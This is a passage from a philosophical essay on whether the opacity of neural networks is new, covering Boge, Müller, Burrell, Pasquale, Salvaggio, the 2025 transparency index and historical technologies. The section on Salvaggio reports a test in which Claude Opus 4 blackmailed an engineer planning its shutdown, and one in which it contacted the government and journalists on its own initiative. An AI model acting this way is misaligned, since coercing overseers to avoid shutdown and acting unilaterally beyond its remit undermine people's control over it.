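Vacura sees a sharp break between the fourth stage and the fifth, with some AI on each side. He groups older AI programs, such as expert systems built from if-then rules, with industrial robots, and thinks the shared name "artificial intelligence" obscures how large the later step was. He calls a rule-based machine "completely epistemically transparent." Somebody can identify the cause of each of its movements, and a human author's intention lies behind that cause. If the machine misbehaves, people can stop it, diagnose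 the fault and trust it again. They can't fully do this with a large network, whose behavior they can predict only probabilistically, and Vacura thinks they should trust it less for that reason.

He doubts that such a system is still a tool in the ordinary sense. He says it is a tool in the way a dog is, a comparison he takes from the philosopher John Sullins. People have bred dogs for thousands of years and train them for tasks from attacking to guiding the blind, but no trainer can control or predict everything a dog does.

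The comparison may weaken his case. If dogs count as technology, as Sullins holds, then long before steam engines people had partly autonomous helpers whose inner workings nobody could explain, and the defining features of the fifth stage are ancient. If dogs don't count, the resemblance shows little about the history of technology. Vacura could answer that nobody built the dog, whereas engineers build the network and still can't explain it. That seems to be the right answer, but then his case, like Olah's saying, depends on how the network came about rather than on its autonomy or unpredictability.

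He also overstates the unpredictability. In his conclusion he calls current systems "fully unpredictable", which contradicts his own remark about probabilities. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a soup recipe in Spanish will almost certainly get one.

### Are rule-based machines transparent?

Vacura's claim of a break also requires that earlier machines were transparent. He reasons that a rule-based machine is fully predictable because people can comprehend both its operations and the number of them. A model by the economist Thomas Schelling, which Sullivan describes in detail in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, shows that this inference fails even for very short rules.

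Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. If more than 70 percent of a coin's neighbors are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this continues until no coin has to move. A coin with eight neighbors stays if at least three are of its own kind, yet the board still ends up segregated. The modeler can't predict which coins will move or where they will end up, and if the program picks the next coin at random, nobody could predict this even in theory. No rule in the program is about segregation. The behavior emerges from the rules, much as Amodei says a model's abilities emerge from training.

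Schelling's model is easy to understand, because anyone can retrace the moves and see why clusters form. Large conventional programs, such as the ATLAS simulation software that no physicist will ever read in full, are harder to understand. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was already complaining about incomprehensible programs in the 1970s. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue that the parts of a climate model become so entangled over its development that scientists struggle to trace its successes and failures to particular parts. Vacura's description fits a welding robot on a production line but not a climate model, even though people wrote all of the climate model's rules too.

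His explanation of why networks are opaque further weakens the case for a difference in kind, because it relies heavily on their trillions of connections. If size were the reason, a network would differ from a very large program only in degree.

A better reason for putting the break where he does is that people wrote each part of the ATLAS software for a purpose, whereas nobody intended any single weight in a trained network to do anything in particular. That difference holds even where the parts written for a purpose add up to a system nobody can survey.

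### Müller's three kinds of opacity

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, approaches the subject from data protection and argues that people mind opacity because they expect one another to justify their decisions. Someone whom a bank refuses a credit card wants a good reason, and a causal account of what happened in the computer wouldn't satisfy her. Müller then distinguishes kinds of opacity by who can't give the justification and for how long.

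In *shallow* opacity, the applicant doesn't know why the system rejected her, but the bank could find out if it wanted to. Müller treats this as a matter of power that can arise with any use of data to make decisions. In *standard* opacity, the bank's experts can't explain the result either. Müller says this kind is specific to AI, and more exactly to machine learning, because a network extracts patterns from data without its programmers knowing how the patterns came about. He thinks the problem is especially severe when the program learns without feedback about which patterns are correct or useful, because it may then find patterns that nobody was looking for and nobody can explain.

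*Deep* opacity concerns what a collection of data might reveal, so it is a different problem rather than a more extreme version of the same one. Müller gives the example of premature babies in intensive care, whose monitors produce a continuous stream of readings. Hospitals used to discard almost all of these readings without knowing what they could reveal. When researchers analyzed the full stream, they found early signs of potentially fatal conditions that showed up before any symptoms.

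The same thing can happen to private information. A column listing nationalities won't identify most residents of a city, but it may identify the only Icelander in a village and so reveal everything else in her row. Even a perfect expert can't predict what future methods will extract from a dataset, or what someone will learn by combining it with another. Müller concludes that nobody can guarantee anonymity, and that people who consent to the use of their data don't know what they are consenting to.

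The deepest of his three kinds of opacity doesn't require AI. A parish register from 1750 has it, because the clerk could not have guessed what a modern geneticist would do with the entries. AI makes the problem more pressing by making patterns easier to find, but anyone who wants to show that AI is opaque in a new way has to rely on the standard kind.

Müller could say more to defend that claim. He does not examine any older technology that its makers could not explain. He is also unclear about whether experts can overcome standard opacity. At one point he says it concerns what experts can know "even after research", but he introduces deep opacity by contrasting it with a kind that an expert can overcome. If experts can overcome standard opacity, its novelty may be temporary.

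### What has the network learned?

Boge makes a narrower claim and defends it better. One can ask how a complicated simulation or a neural network works, what happens in a particular run and how the output comes about. Boge argues that with a network, one can also ask what it has learned, meaning which information it has extracted from its data. He thinks the opacity of AI has a new dimension because people often can't answer that question.

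Even with a tiny network, someone could know what it computes without knowing how. The two networks for "exclusive or" reached the same four answers by different steps.

Boge's main example is the experiment on recognizing a new particle by Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, and its details affect what it proves. Each simulated collision produced an electron and a positron. In some cases the pair came from the new particle, which had a mass of 1,000 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), and in others from an ordinary photon. The network received the energies $E_1$ and $E_2$ and the momenta $\vec{p}_1$ and $\vec{p}_2$ of the electron and positron, and had to tell the two kinds of event apart. A physicist would do so by calculating the "invariant mass" of the pair. In units where the speed of light is 1, it is given by

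$m^2 = (E_1 + E_2)^2 - |\vec{p}_1 + \vec{p}_2|^2$

$m$ tends to be close to 1,000 GeV when the heavy particle produced the pair, but it has no such peak in the photon events. Nobody gave the network this formula.

Chang and colleagues scored each network by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen event with the new particle above a randomly chosen photon event. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. A network with three hidden layers scored 0.989, and supplying the mass as an extra input hardly changed this. A network without hidden layers, which can only weigh and add its inputs before a final squashing step, scored 0.746 without the mass and 0.939 with it. Apparently the deeper network was already extracting all the useful information in the mass from the raw numbers.

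To check this, the physicists removed the information about mass using a method they called "planing". They weighted each event in inverse proportion to how common its mass was. Suppose 500 events with the new particle have masses around 1,000 GeV and ten have masses around 700. Each of the 500 then counts for 1/500 and each of the ten for 1/10, so both groups carry the same total weight. Once the physicists had done this across the whole range of masses for both kinds of event, mass no longer helped to distinguish the two kinds. They trained new networks on the reweighted data, and the deep ones scored 0.494, no better than guessing.

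Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, describe this as if a single successful network had lost its ability. But the physicists trained new networks, so the failure directly shows that the data, apart from the mass, contain nothing that a network of this design can use. The original network must therefore have used the information about mass in some form, or it could not have scored 0.989. It doesn't follow that anything inside it corresponds to the formula. Chang and colleagues make this point themselves with a simpler network, which learned to separate dots inside a circle from dots outside. It drew a roughly circular border but had no way to identify that border as a circle.

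So Boge goes a little too far when he says that the network must have discovered the relevant quantities itself, but this doesn't weaken his main argument. Chang and colleagues found out what information their network used without examining its weights, and how the network processes that information is still unknown. Boge pairs their experiment with a study by Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who tracked how much information the layers of a network retained about its inputs and outputs during training. They used arbitrary patterns of dots because it didn't matter to them what the network was learning. Later researchers disputed how general their findings were, but Boge needs only the fact that people can investigate what a network learns separately from how it processes information.

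### Patterns without names

On Boge's account, the question of what has been learned does not arise for simulations, because scientists begin with a concept of the thing they want to simulate and write it into the code. Somebody has therefore put in whatever makes the starting values lead to a certain result. With a network, scientists begin with data, and training picks out the information that makes the predictions succeed.

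AI can produce impressive scientific results and still leave scientists puzzled. AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the folded shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, has helped supply more than 200 million predicted structures, compared with roughly 300,000 determined by experiment. Boge points out that biologists still want to know why a protein folds as it does.

When researchers have found out what a network learned, they usually knew what to look for. Raban Iten and colleagues trained a network on the positions of the sun and planets as seen from Earth, and forced all the information through a layer of only a few units. Those units came to represent angles in a system with the sun at its center, but only somebody who knew Copernicus's answer could have recognized this. Boge and de Regt note that when Chang and colleagues planed away the mass, the distributions of the other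 quantities barely changed. Physicists who lacked the concept of invariant mass might not have noticed anything missing.

The best evidence Boge and de Regt cite that a network could learn something for which people have no concept comes from a 2019 study of image recognition by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. Some patterns in pictures correlate with the correct label, but a slight disturbance destroys them. Ilyas and colleagues built a set of training pictures in which only these fragile patterns were useful. A network trained on this set did very well on ordinary pictures, so ordinary pictures must also contain informative fragile patterns, even though people don't notice them. This is better evidence for unfamiliar concepts than the physics experiment, where the hidden quantity was one that every particle physicist uses. Still, patterns in photographs are a long way from a new concept in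 physics, which Boge and de Regt treat only as a possibility.

### How the opacity can be both old and new

Boge argued with Grünke that every level of opacity occurs without AI, and he now says that AI's opacity has a dimension of its own. These claims are compatible, because the levels measure how firmly something is out of reach, while the new dimension concerns what is out of reach.

Boge concedes a good deal to the other side. Having a machine learn new facts makes the method itself opaque, but he accepts that this isn't new either, since methods of measurement can be opaque in themselves. He thinks only the uncertainty about what the machine has found out is new. This claim is much weaker than Amodei's, so it is easier to believe.

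Even this may have a precedent in Vacura's dogs. A handler who rewards a dog for finding explosives knows how she trained it and can test how often it is right, but she need not know which vapors it reacts to, or even whether it reacts to the explosive rather than the packaging. The reward determines which results count as correct but not which cues the dog uses, and the same is true of training a network. A defender of Boge can reply that he was comparing networks with simulations and other scientific models, not with animals. The dimension of opacity he describes therefore seems new among things people construct, but not among technologies in general if those include trained animals.

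### Is opacity what blocks understanding?

Sullivan agrees that engineers don't fully know how deep networks determine their outputs, but she denies that this is the main obstacle to learning about the world from them. She thinks people can often use a model to understand something else without understanding much about how the model works. For example, a computer can work out $7!$, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 7, by keeping a running product, or by first working out $6!$, which requires first working out $5!$, and so on. Both methods give 5,040, and a climate scientist whose model uses that number can explain the climate equally well without knowing which method the computer used.

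Sullivan uses Schelling's model to illustrate what she thinks does matter. Schelling wanted to know whether individual preferences alone, without institutional racism, could produce segregation. His coin model showed that they could, but not that they had done so in any actual city. For years nobody had evidence that such preferences were driving people's moves, and when researchers eventually tested this, they found some limited support. Watching individual coins more closely would not have provided that evidence. Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon.

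She applies the same standard to networks. One of her examples is Deep Patient, which used large numbers of medical records to predict conditions such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes more accurately than competing models. In her view, a lack of evidence linking the model to the diseases, rather than the model's opacity, is chiefly what keeps doctors from understanding them better. If she is right, scientists would be wrong to focus their worry on the opacity of AI, even if it is entirely new.

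Boge replies that this "does not go far enough", because with AI it is also unclear what information the system has extracted. Schelling's case supports him, since anyone who read the rule for the coins knew the proposed cause and so knew what to look for in real neighborhoods. Nobody has stated in comparable terms what Deep Patient bases its predictions on, so a researcher who wants to strengthen its link to schizophrenia doesn't know whether to investigate genes, prescriptions or the habits of the doctors who filled in the records. Somebody knows the overall rule in Sullivan's harmless examples, even though details are hidden, whereas in a trained network the overall rule is also unknown.

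The planing experiment suggests that Sullivan and Boge are each partly right. As Sullivan would expect, the physicists could connect the network's success to a real physical quantity without knowing the network's inner workings. But they first needed an answer to Boge's question.

Philosophers still disagree about whether AI opacity is new in kind. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026) treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, a term philosophers often use for models that fit the data without explaining what produces them. Balmer's formula was a model of this type, but it contained a whole number $n$ whose meaning Bohr's theory could later explain. A neural network's weights offer no equally obvious starting point for an explanation.

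## The view that the opacity comes from secrecy and rhetoric

Some critics of the technology industry think most of the opacity of AI is what Müller calls shallow, meaning that somebody could explain a result but doesn't. In their view, companies make AI opaque partly by keeping facts to themselves and partly by talking about their products as if nobody could understand them.

### Burrell's three forms

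Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks* is about systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. She distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people can't read code. The third comes from machine learning itself, which optimizes over far more dimensions than a person can reason about, in a way that needn't match the meanings people look for.

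A spam filter can show how these differ. An essay in Eurozine about incomprehensible software describes one that its author wrote for Twitter in 2008. The program checked, for example, whether more than 17 of an account's last 20 tweets contained a link, and whether its description had words such as "free" or "bargain". It added a point for each yes, subtracted one for each no, and classed an account with three or more points as a spammer.

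While the programmer keeps the list private, everyone else faces Burrell's first form of opacity. If the programmer publishes the code, people who can't read code still face the second, although a friend could explain the list to them in a couple of minutes. The third doesn't arise, because a person chose every question and decided how much each answer counted. Suppose a learning program sets the importance of thousands of features by trial and error, until it can tell known spam from known non-spam. Publishing the result would give everyone a long list of numbers, and learning to program wouldn't enable people to work out from those numbers why a message was marked as spam.

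A company can end its secrecy by publishing, and schools can reduce technical illiteracy, but neither remedy works on Burrell's third form of opacity, which comes from the way machine learning itself works. People who blame companies more than mathematics can accept, as Burrell does, that all three forms exist and still argue that secrecy does most of the harm, even though the third form gets most of the attention.

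(Secrecy sometimes has a decent excuse. A spammer who had read the 2008 list would have known to leave out the links.)

### Secret scores

The law professor Frank Pasquale made the best-known case against secrecy in *The Black Box Society* (2015). The title plays on two meanings of "black box", the recorder in an aircraft and a device whose workings are hidden. Pasquale compares the situation to a one-way mirror, since firms record what people do but people can't see what the firms do with the records.

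Pasquale examines reputation, search and finance. Data brokers combine public and private records to draw conclusions about people, and other businesses use the resulting scores to reward or penalize them. Credit scoring methods have spread to medicine, policing and hiring. In finance, he finds that the formulas are complicated, that firms treat them as trade secrets, and that employees who reveal them can go to prison under laws against economic espionage. So a borrower may be unable to find out whether her rating depends on biased or mistaken data.

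One of Pasquale's examples from the internet shows how little it can take to clear up this kind of opacity. In September 2011 many people were tweeting about the Occupy Wall Street protests, but the protest's hashtags didn't appear in Twitter's list of trending topics. Supporters accused the company of censorship. Twitter replied that the list depended on how fast a topic was gaining tweets, not on how popular it was, and the argument died down. The explanation required no research because people at Twitter already knew it. But the protesters had to take the company's word for it, which is one reason Pasquale wants outsiders to have rights of inspection. He also thinks people should be able to see and correct the data that firms hold about them.

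Most of his cases don't depend on machine learning. A credit bureau withholds its formula just as a manufacturer withholds the recipe for a glue. To the extent that AI is opaque for this reason, its opacity isn't new, and the secrecy view leads to the same conclusion as the view that AI is one more hidden tool. For such systems the third premise of the black-box argument is false, since somebody understands how they produce their results.

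### Enchanted determinism

AI companies often announce that they don't understand their own products, so secrecy can't be the critics' whole explanation. The critics reply that these announcements benefit the companies.

Campolo and Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism*, describe a way of talking about deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) that credits the systems with superhuman accuracy and insight while claiming that nobody can fully explain how they get their results. The subtitle, "Power without Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence", sums up what they think this combination achieves. For example, a firm that sells software for choosing job candidates could advertise the software's accuracy when it picks well. When it rejects a good candidate, the firm could say that nobody can understand how the software works, so that nobody seems responsible for the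 mistake.

Thomasen and Kellen (2025), in *Smoke & Mirrors*, apply this criticism to law. They argue that magical language suggests a technology that generates itself, which hides its developers' role in what it does. They say companies use such language to avoid legal or moral responsibility. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) adds that even supposed critics of AI often repeat the makers' grandest claims. It mentions a privacy center at Georgetown University that decided in 2022 to stop using the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" because it thought they misled the public.

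The critics are right that ignorance is a poor excuse. If a dog bites a neighbor, its owner can't explain what went on in the dog's brain, but few people would excuse her for that reason. A company that chooses to sell a system it can't explain can likewise be held responsible for that choice.

But a statement can be both convenient and true. Campolo and Crawford themselves write that there is little theory to explain why deep learning works as well as it does, but they object to how companies use this ignorance. Their criticism is therefore compatible with the third premise, though it gives us a reason not to accept the premise merely because a company asserts it.

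### "The Black Box Myth"

The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio goes further in *The Black Box Myth* (2025), an essay for Tech Policy Press. He discusses a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 play an assistant at a fictional company. The prompt included emails from an engineer who was planning to shut the system down, and the emails implied that he was cheating on his spouse. Blackmail appeared in 84 percent of the resulting texts. The news site Axios reported the result dramatically and told readers that the insides of such models are a black box.

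Salvaggio objects that the testers had left the model only two options, blackmail or shutdown, and that the model continued the story they had set up. In another test, Anthropic's researchers told the model to "act boldly in service of your values", and it wrote emails to the government and to journalists about fraud in an imaginary drug trial. He thinks neither result shows a moral decision. In his view, the remaining opacity lies in how the network derived its statistical associations from an enormous amount of text, and a reader who imagines a hidden conscience in the black box has misunderstood what it is.

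He claims that the myth helps companies in several ways. It helps sell their products by making them seem more mysterious than they are, even sublime. It also disguises a defect, because without the awe, a product that its maker can't fully control would look shoddy. It encourages fears of doom that shift concern from real people to hypothetical future systems. And it confuses the public about which facts nobody knows and which facts companies simply don't share.

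The last claim matters most here, and Salvaggio has a good example in Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk had promised an AI that would seek the truth about the nature of the universe. According to Salvaggio, Grok was an ordinary language model whose distinctive character came from one line in its *system prompt*. A system prompt is text that a company puts before a user's conversation to steer the model. In that line, xAI told Grok to give "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Someone who had never heard of system prompts might have looked inside the network for the source of Grok's opinions, even though it was an instruction that an employee had written in plain English.

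His treatment of the blackmail test is less convincing. The scene the testers wrote explains why blackmail was a likely continuation, but not why the figure was 84 percent instead of 40. It is also little help in predicting what a model will do in situations nobody has staged.

Companies may have a commercial reason to exaggerate the mystery, but they also have a strong reason to solve it. Salvaggio says that the industry is eager to find out how its networks work, because engineers can't edit a model they can't read, and companies want control over what their models produce. He concedes that Amodei is right that people don't understand what goes on inside the networks, but objects that companies use this one real gap in understanding to make everything else about AI seem unknowable too.

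### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies hold back. It scores 13 companies on what they tell the public about their main foundation model, a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots and image generators. This third edition of the index covers the models that were the companies' flagships in May 2025.

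The score is a count. There are 100 yes-or-no questions, and a company gets one point for each fact it discloses in enough detail.

| Part of the index | Example of a question | Questions | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the model | What are the five largest sources of licensed data? | 34 | 9.2 |
| The model and its release | Can outsiders reproduce the company's tests? | 30 | 13.8 |
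| Use after release | Does the company publish a default system prompt? | 36 | 17.8 |

Seven companies filled in reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 answers, agreed on 89.4 percent, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

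The final average was just under 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic got 46 (43 in one passage of the paper), Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35. Midjourney and xAI got 14 each.

Companies revealed least about how they made their models. Eight of the 13 earned no points for describing the properties of their training data, such as its size or the languages in it. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press had reported licensing deals at other companies. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, didn't publish even basic information such as the model's size and architecture. Twelve published results of capability tests, but only two released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them, and none reported how much the test questions overlapped with the training data.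 If they overlap a lot, a good result may only show that the model has seen the answers. All 13 companies published rules about what customers may do with their models, but no detailed statistics on how much customers use them.

Wan and colleagues offer some reasons why companies withhold information. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to discuss training data, companies regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage, and publishing a list of risks might help someone sue. But these pressures affect the whole industry, and companies' scores still range from 14 to 95. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it.

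This spread is the best evidence for the secrecy view. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing how it made its model, while Midjourney and the French company Mistral earned none. All three companies' neural networks are hard to interpret, so that difficulty can't explain the difference, and it doesn't prevent a company from naming its data sources.

The decline since 2024, when the average was 58, is weaker evidence. Only nine of the questions stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others harder. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74 to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). At least some of the decline is real, though, because AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

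More recent reports show little sign of improvement. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's yearly AI survey, reports that companies rarely share training code. It also reports that the models the survey tracked in 2025 were most often released only through the company's own interface. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety think tank, graded nine companies in 2026 on six topics, including information sharing. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that no company got an A on any topic.

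The index is of limited use for judging the black-box argument because none of its 100 questions is about whether a company can explain how its model arrives at an output. It measures only what companies could disclose if they chose to, so a company could score 100 without knowing what function its network had learned.

### Models with public weights

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, wrote that programs aren't black boxes, because people designed them and "we can open them up and look inside." Sudmann (2019), in *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes them and asks what openness can achieve if deep learning is a black box that perhaps can't be opened.

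Secrecy doesn't fully explain the opacity of AI, because researchers understand models with public weights, such as Kimi K3, less well than they understand ordinary published software. They can run such a model as often as they like and record the activity of every unit, but they still can't say how it produces most of its outputs.

A defender of the secrecy view can object that the test isn't fair, because public weights are only part of what a company knows, and the missing training data might explain the model. DeepSeek and Alibaba release their weights but still scored only 32 and 26 on the transparency index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

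Access to the training data would explain some of a model's behavior. Salvaggio points out that what appears most often in the data tends to appear most often in the output, so a researcher who had the data could trace a model's favorite phrases or prejudices to their source. But some people have all the data and still don't understand the resulting model. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that released its model's weights, data and training code, but no description of the learned function, presumably because it had none to release. The physicists who trained a network to recognize a new particle had made all the data themselves, and they still needed an experiment to find out what the network relied on. Amodei's engineers don't understand their models either, though they can see whatever Anthropic keeps from the public.

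The Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, is an older and more modest example. In 2008 the *New York Times* reported that a contestant, Chris Volinsky, had admitted that his team's program had become a black box. The Eurozine essayist, who suspected the press of mystifying algorithms, later asked Volinsky on Twitter whether the report was fair, and he said it was. The final version combined more than 800 models, and there was "no way to comprehend that fully." Secrecy doesn't explain why Volinsky found the program opaque, since his own team had built it.

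So secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Public weights still make a practical difference, because independent researchers can check a company's claims without its permission, and the company can't replace the model halfway through their work. Sudmann doubts that companies release their technology for such reasons. He thinks they more likely want to show off, outdo one another and attract talented staff.

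### What disclosure would settle

Salvaggio separates *transparency*, by which he means that a company publishes its decisions, from *interpretability*, which concerns what happens inside the network. If a hospital uses a large network to decide which patients to see first, a patient might have the following questions.

| The patient's question | Would full disclosure settle it? |
|---|---|
| What kinds of records did the company train the model on? | Yes |
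| What instructions did the company or the hospital give the model? | Yes |
| How often was it wrong in tests on people of my age? | Yes, if somebody ran the tests |
| Who decided to use it here, and who can overrule it? | Yes |
| What in my record put me at the bottom of the list? | Often not |
| How will it treat a patient unlike any in the tests? | No |
| Why did training on these records produce this ranking? | Mostly not |

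Defenders of the secrecy view reply that people most need the first four answers. A patient could use them to show that the hospital had tested the model only on younger people, or to find out whom to complain to. A complete map of the network wouldn't tell her who had decided to buy the model. Salvaggio recalls that activists who challenged black boxes years ago wanted to know such things as what banks were using to automate loan decisions, not the mathematics inside neural networks.

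Salvaggio makes the same point in response to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman said that people don't understand one another's brains neuron by neuron, but they know that other people can follow rules, and they can ask them for their reasons. Salvaggio partly agrees, but adds that people outside the industry don't know which rules the models are supposed to follow, and that companies could simply tell them.

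This is a good reply about priorities. If a government had to choose between published decisions and a theory of neural networks, the published decisions would probably help more people this year, and companies could start publishing them immediately. But publication wouldn't tell affected people everything they want to know. Suppose a bank publishes the data, instructions and test results behind its lending system, and the name of the manager who approved it. A rejected applicant checks her file, finds no errors, and still asks why the bank turned her down. If the system runs on a large neural network, the manager may not know, even if the law entitles the applicant to an answer.

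## What makers of earlier technologies understood

A bank manager who can't explain her own lending system is in a new position only if the makers of earlier tools could explain theirs. The black-box argument assumes that somebody always could. Boge and Grünke's example of a particle detector shows that makers can have gaps in their knowledge, but the physicists who built it still knew how a pixel sensor works. A counterexample to the assumption would be a tool people relied on while nobody knew why it worked.

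"Why it worked" can mean several things, so I ask the same four questions about each technology: did its makers know the parts, did they know the principle, could they predict how it would behave in conditions they hadn't tried, and could they repair or change it on purpose?

Here, knowing a tool's principle means being able to say which natural effects it uses and how they produce the result. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* quotes the economist Brian Arthur's view that every technology uses at least one such effect, and usually several. A spear-thrower and a bow both use leverage, for example, but a bow also stores energy in bent wood and releases it into the arrow. Whether someone can predict what a tool will do is easier to test. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) proposes measuring people's understanding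 of a technology by their answers to what-if questions, and points out that different kinds of understanding call for different questions. The owner of a microwave oven should know what to do if the soup is frozen, while its designer should also know what would happen if the walls were made of glass.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen's engine pumped water out of British mines from 1712. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. In the winter of 1763–64 James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, was repairing a model of one and noticed how much steam it consumed. He worked out that each jet of water also cooled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat the metal before it could fill the cylinder. In 1765 he thought of condensing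 the steam in a separate vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot.

Watt knew the parts, could repair them, and had a good reason for the change he made. What he lacked was a theory of how much work one can get out of a given amount of heat. The French engineer Sadi Carnot took up that question in 1824, more than a century after Newcomen, and complained that people were still improving steam engines almost by chance. He argued that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. In its later form, the largest fraction of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

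$\eta = 1 - \dfrac{T_c}{T_h}$

where $T_h$ and $T_c$ are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C (373 kelvins) and a condenser at 40°C (313 kelvins), the limit is about 16 percent. Watt's engines managed a few percent, and he had no way of knowing how much room for improvement was left. (Carnot reached his conclusion while assuming that heat passes through an engine undiminished, like water through a mill. That is false, and physicists didn't sort it out until around 1850.)

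Watt could describe, in terms a person can follow, how the steam engine produced its results. He didn't need thermodynamics for that, just as one doesn't need a theory of computation to understand the small "exclusive or" network. The makers of a large network mostly lack even that level of description. The steam engine, though the usual example of technology running ahead of science, is therefore a weak counterexample here.

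### Medicines that worked for unknown reasons

Drugs are a better example. When Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, its chemists knew which 21 atoms made up the molecule and how to manufacture it. Nobody knew how it relieved pain until 1971, when the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. His account also explained why aspirin irritates the stomach, since prostaglandins help protect the stomach lining. Before 1971, chemists looking for a better painkiller could alter the molecule and test the result, but they didn't know which process in the body they were trying to affect.

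General anesthetics have gone unexplained for longer. The dentist William Morton gave ether to a surgical patient in a public demonstration in Boston in October 1846. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the more readily an anesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs. This suggested that anesthetics act by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. But some compounds that dissolve well in oil don't put anyone to sleep, and in 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anesthetics can act directly on a protein with no fat present. Most researchers now look for the explanation in the membranes' proteins, but they still disagree about which proteins matter and how acting on them makes a person unconscious.

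Anesthesiologists can nevertheless control the dose closely. They know, for each gas, the concentration at which half of patients no longer move when a surgeon cuts the skin, and how this changes with age. So they can answer many what-if questions without knowing the principle, as long as somebody has measured the answers. (Regulators likewise approve drugs on the strength of trials.)

If the premise of the black-box argument is that someone understood how every earlier tool yielded its results, these drugs refute it. A defender can reply that Bayer knew aspirin as well as anyone can know a chemical and lacked only an understanding of the body, which nobody built, whereas the makers of a neural network don't understand their own product. That difference is real, but it doesn't rescue the premise as it stands, because the result of aspirin is that a headache goes away, and nobody understood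 how aspirin did that.

### Breeding for results

People bred crops and livestock for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Farmers in Mexico began turning teosinte, a wild grass, into maize around 9,000 years ago. In eighteenth-century England, Robert Bakewell mated his best sheep with their close relatives to produce sheep that fattened quickly. Charles Darwin, who knew many breeders, wrote in 1859 that the laws of inheritance were unknown. Gregor Mendel published his work on peas in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed it until 1900.

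Bakewell knew that offspring resemble their parents, and he could change his flock by choosing which sheep to mate. But he chose results without choosing the mechanism that produced them. Selective breeding also brought side effects, as when breeders who wanted flat-faced bulldogs got dogs that struggle to breathe.

Training a network, like breeding, selects for results, so Vacura's dogs are a precedent. But a breeder starts with an animal that already works, while training usually starts with random numbers. Bakewell also couldn't see any genes, whereas a network's developers can read every weight.

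### What Hadza bow makers know

Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood could ask living toolmakers how a very old technology works, which nobody can do with the people who domesticated maize. The Hadza of northern Tanzania hunt with bows that the men make themselves. Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues (2017) found that about 70 percent of the energy stored in a drawn Hadza bow ends up in the arrow, similar to published figures for modern recurve bows.

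Harris and Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months. According to Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), they interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. They asked how small changes to the bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise. For example, they asked whether the arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow took more strength to draw, or if the string sat farther from the inside of the bow. The researchers compared the answers with what engineers have found by experiment.

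The Hadza bow makers understood only some of the trade-offs. Some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than aim for the best performance. Older men did no better than younger ones, and there was no evidence that some individuals knew significantly more than the rest, although earlier reports had described recognized experts.

That last finding bears on the black-box argument because the obvious defense of its premise is that a master understands his tool, even if an ordinary craftsman may not. Harris and Wood looked for such masters and found none. With 64 people they could easily have missed a small difference, but a few experts who knew all the answers should have stood out.

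Makers sometimes found good designs before engineers did. American scientists worked out that a bow limb with a rectangular cross-section is less likely to break because the strain spreads more evenly across its width. They designed a flatbow on that basis and considered it new (Low-tech Magazine, 2022). Native Americans had been using flatbows for centuries, and archaeologists later dug up prehistoric ones, including one from about 4,500 years ago.

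The Hadza understand a good deal about bows. They know every part, can make a bow from local wood, and can predict the effect of several changes. Harris thinks some features of Hadza equipment are more likely than others to depend on causal knowledge, and he doesn't regard cultural inheritance and individual understanding as rival explanations.

### A wheel that got faster

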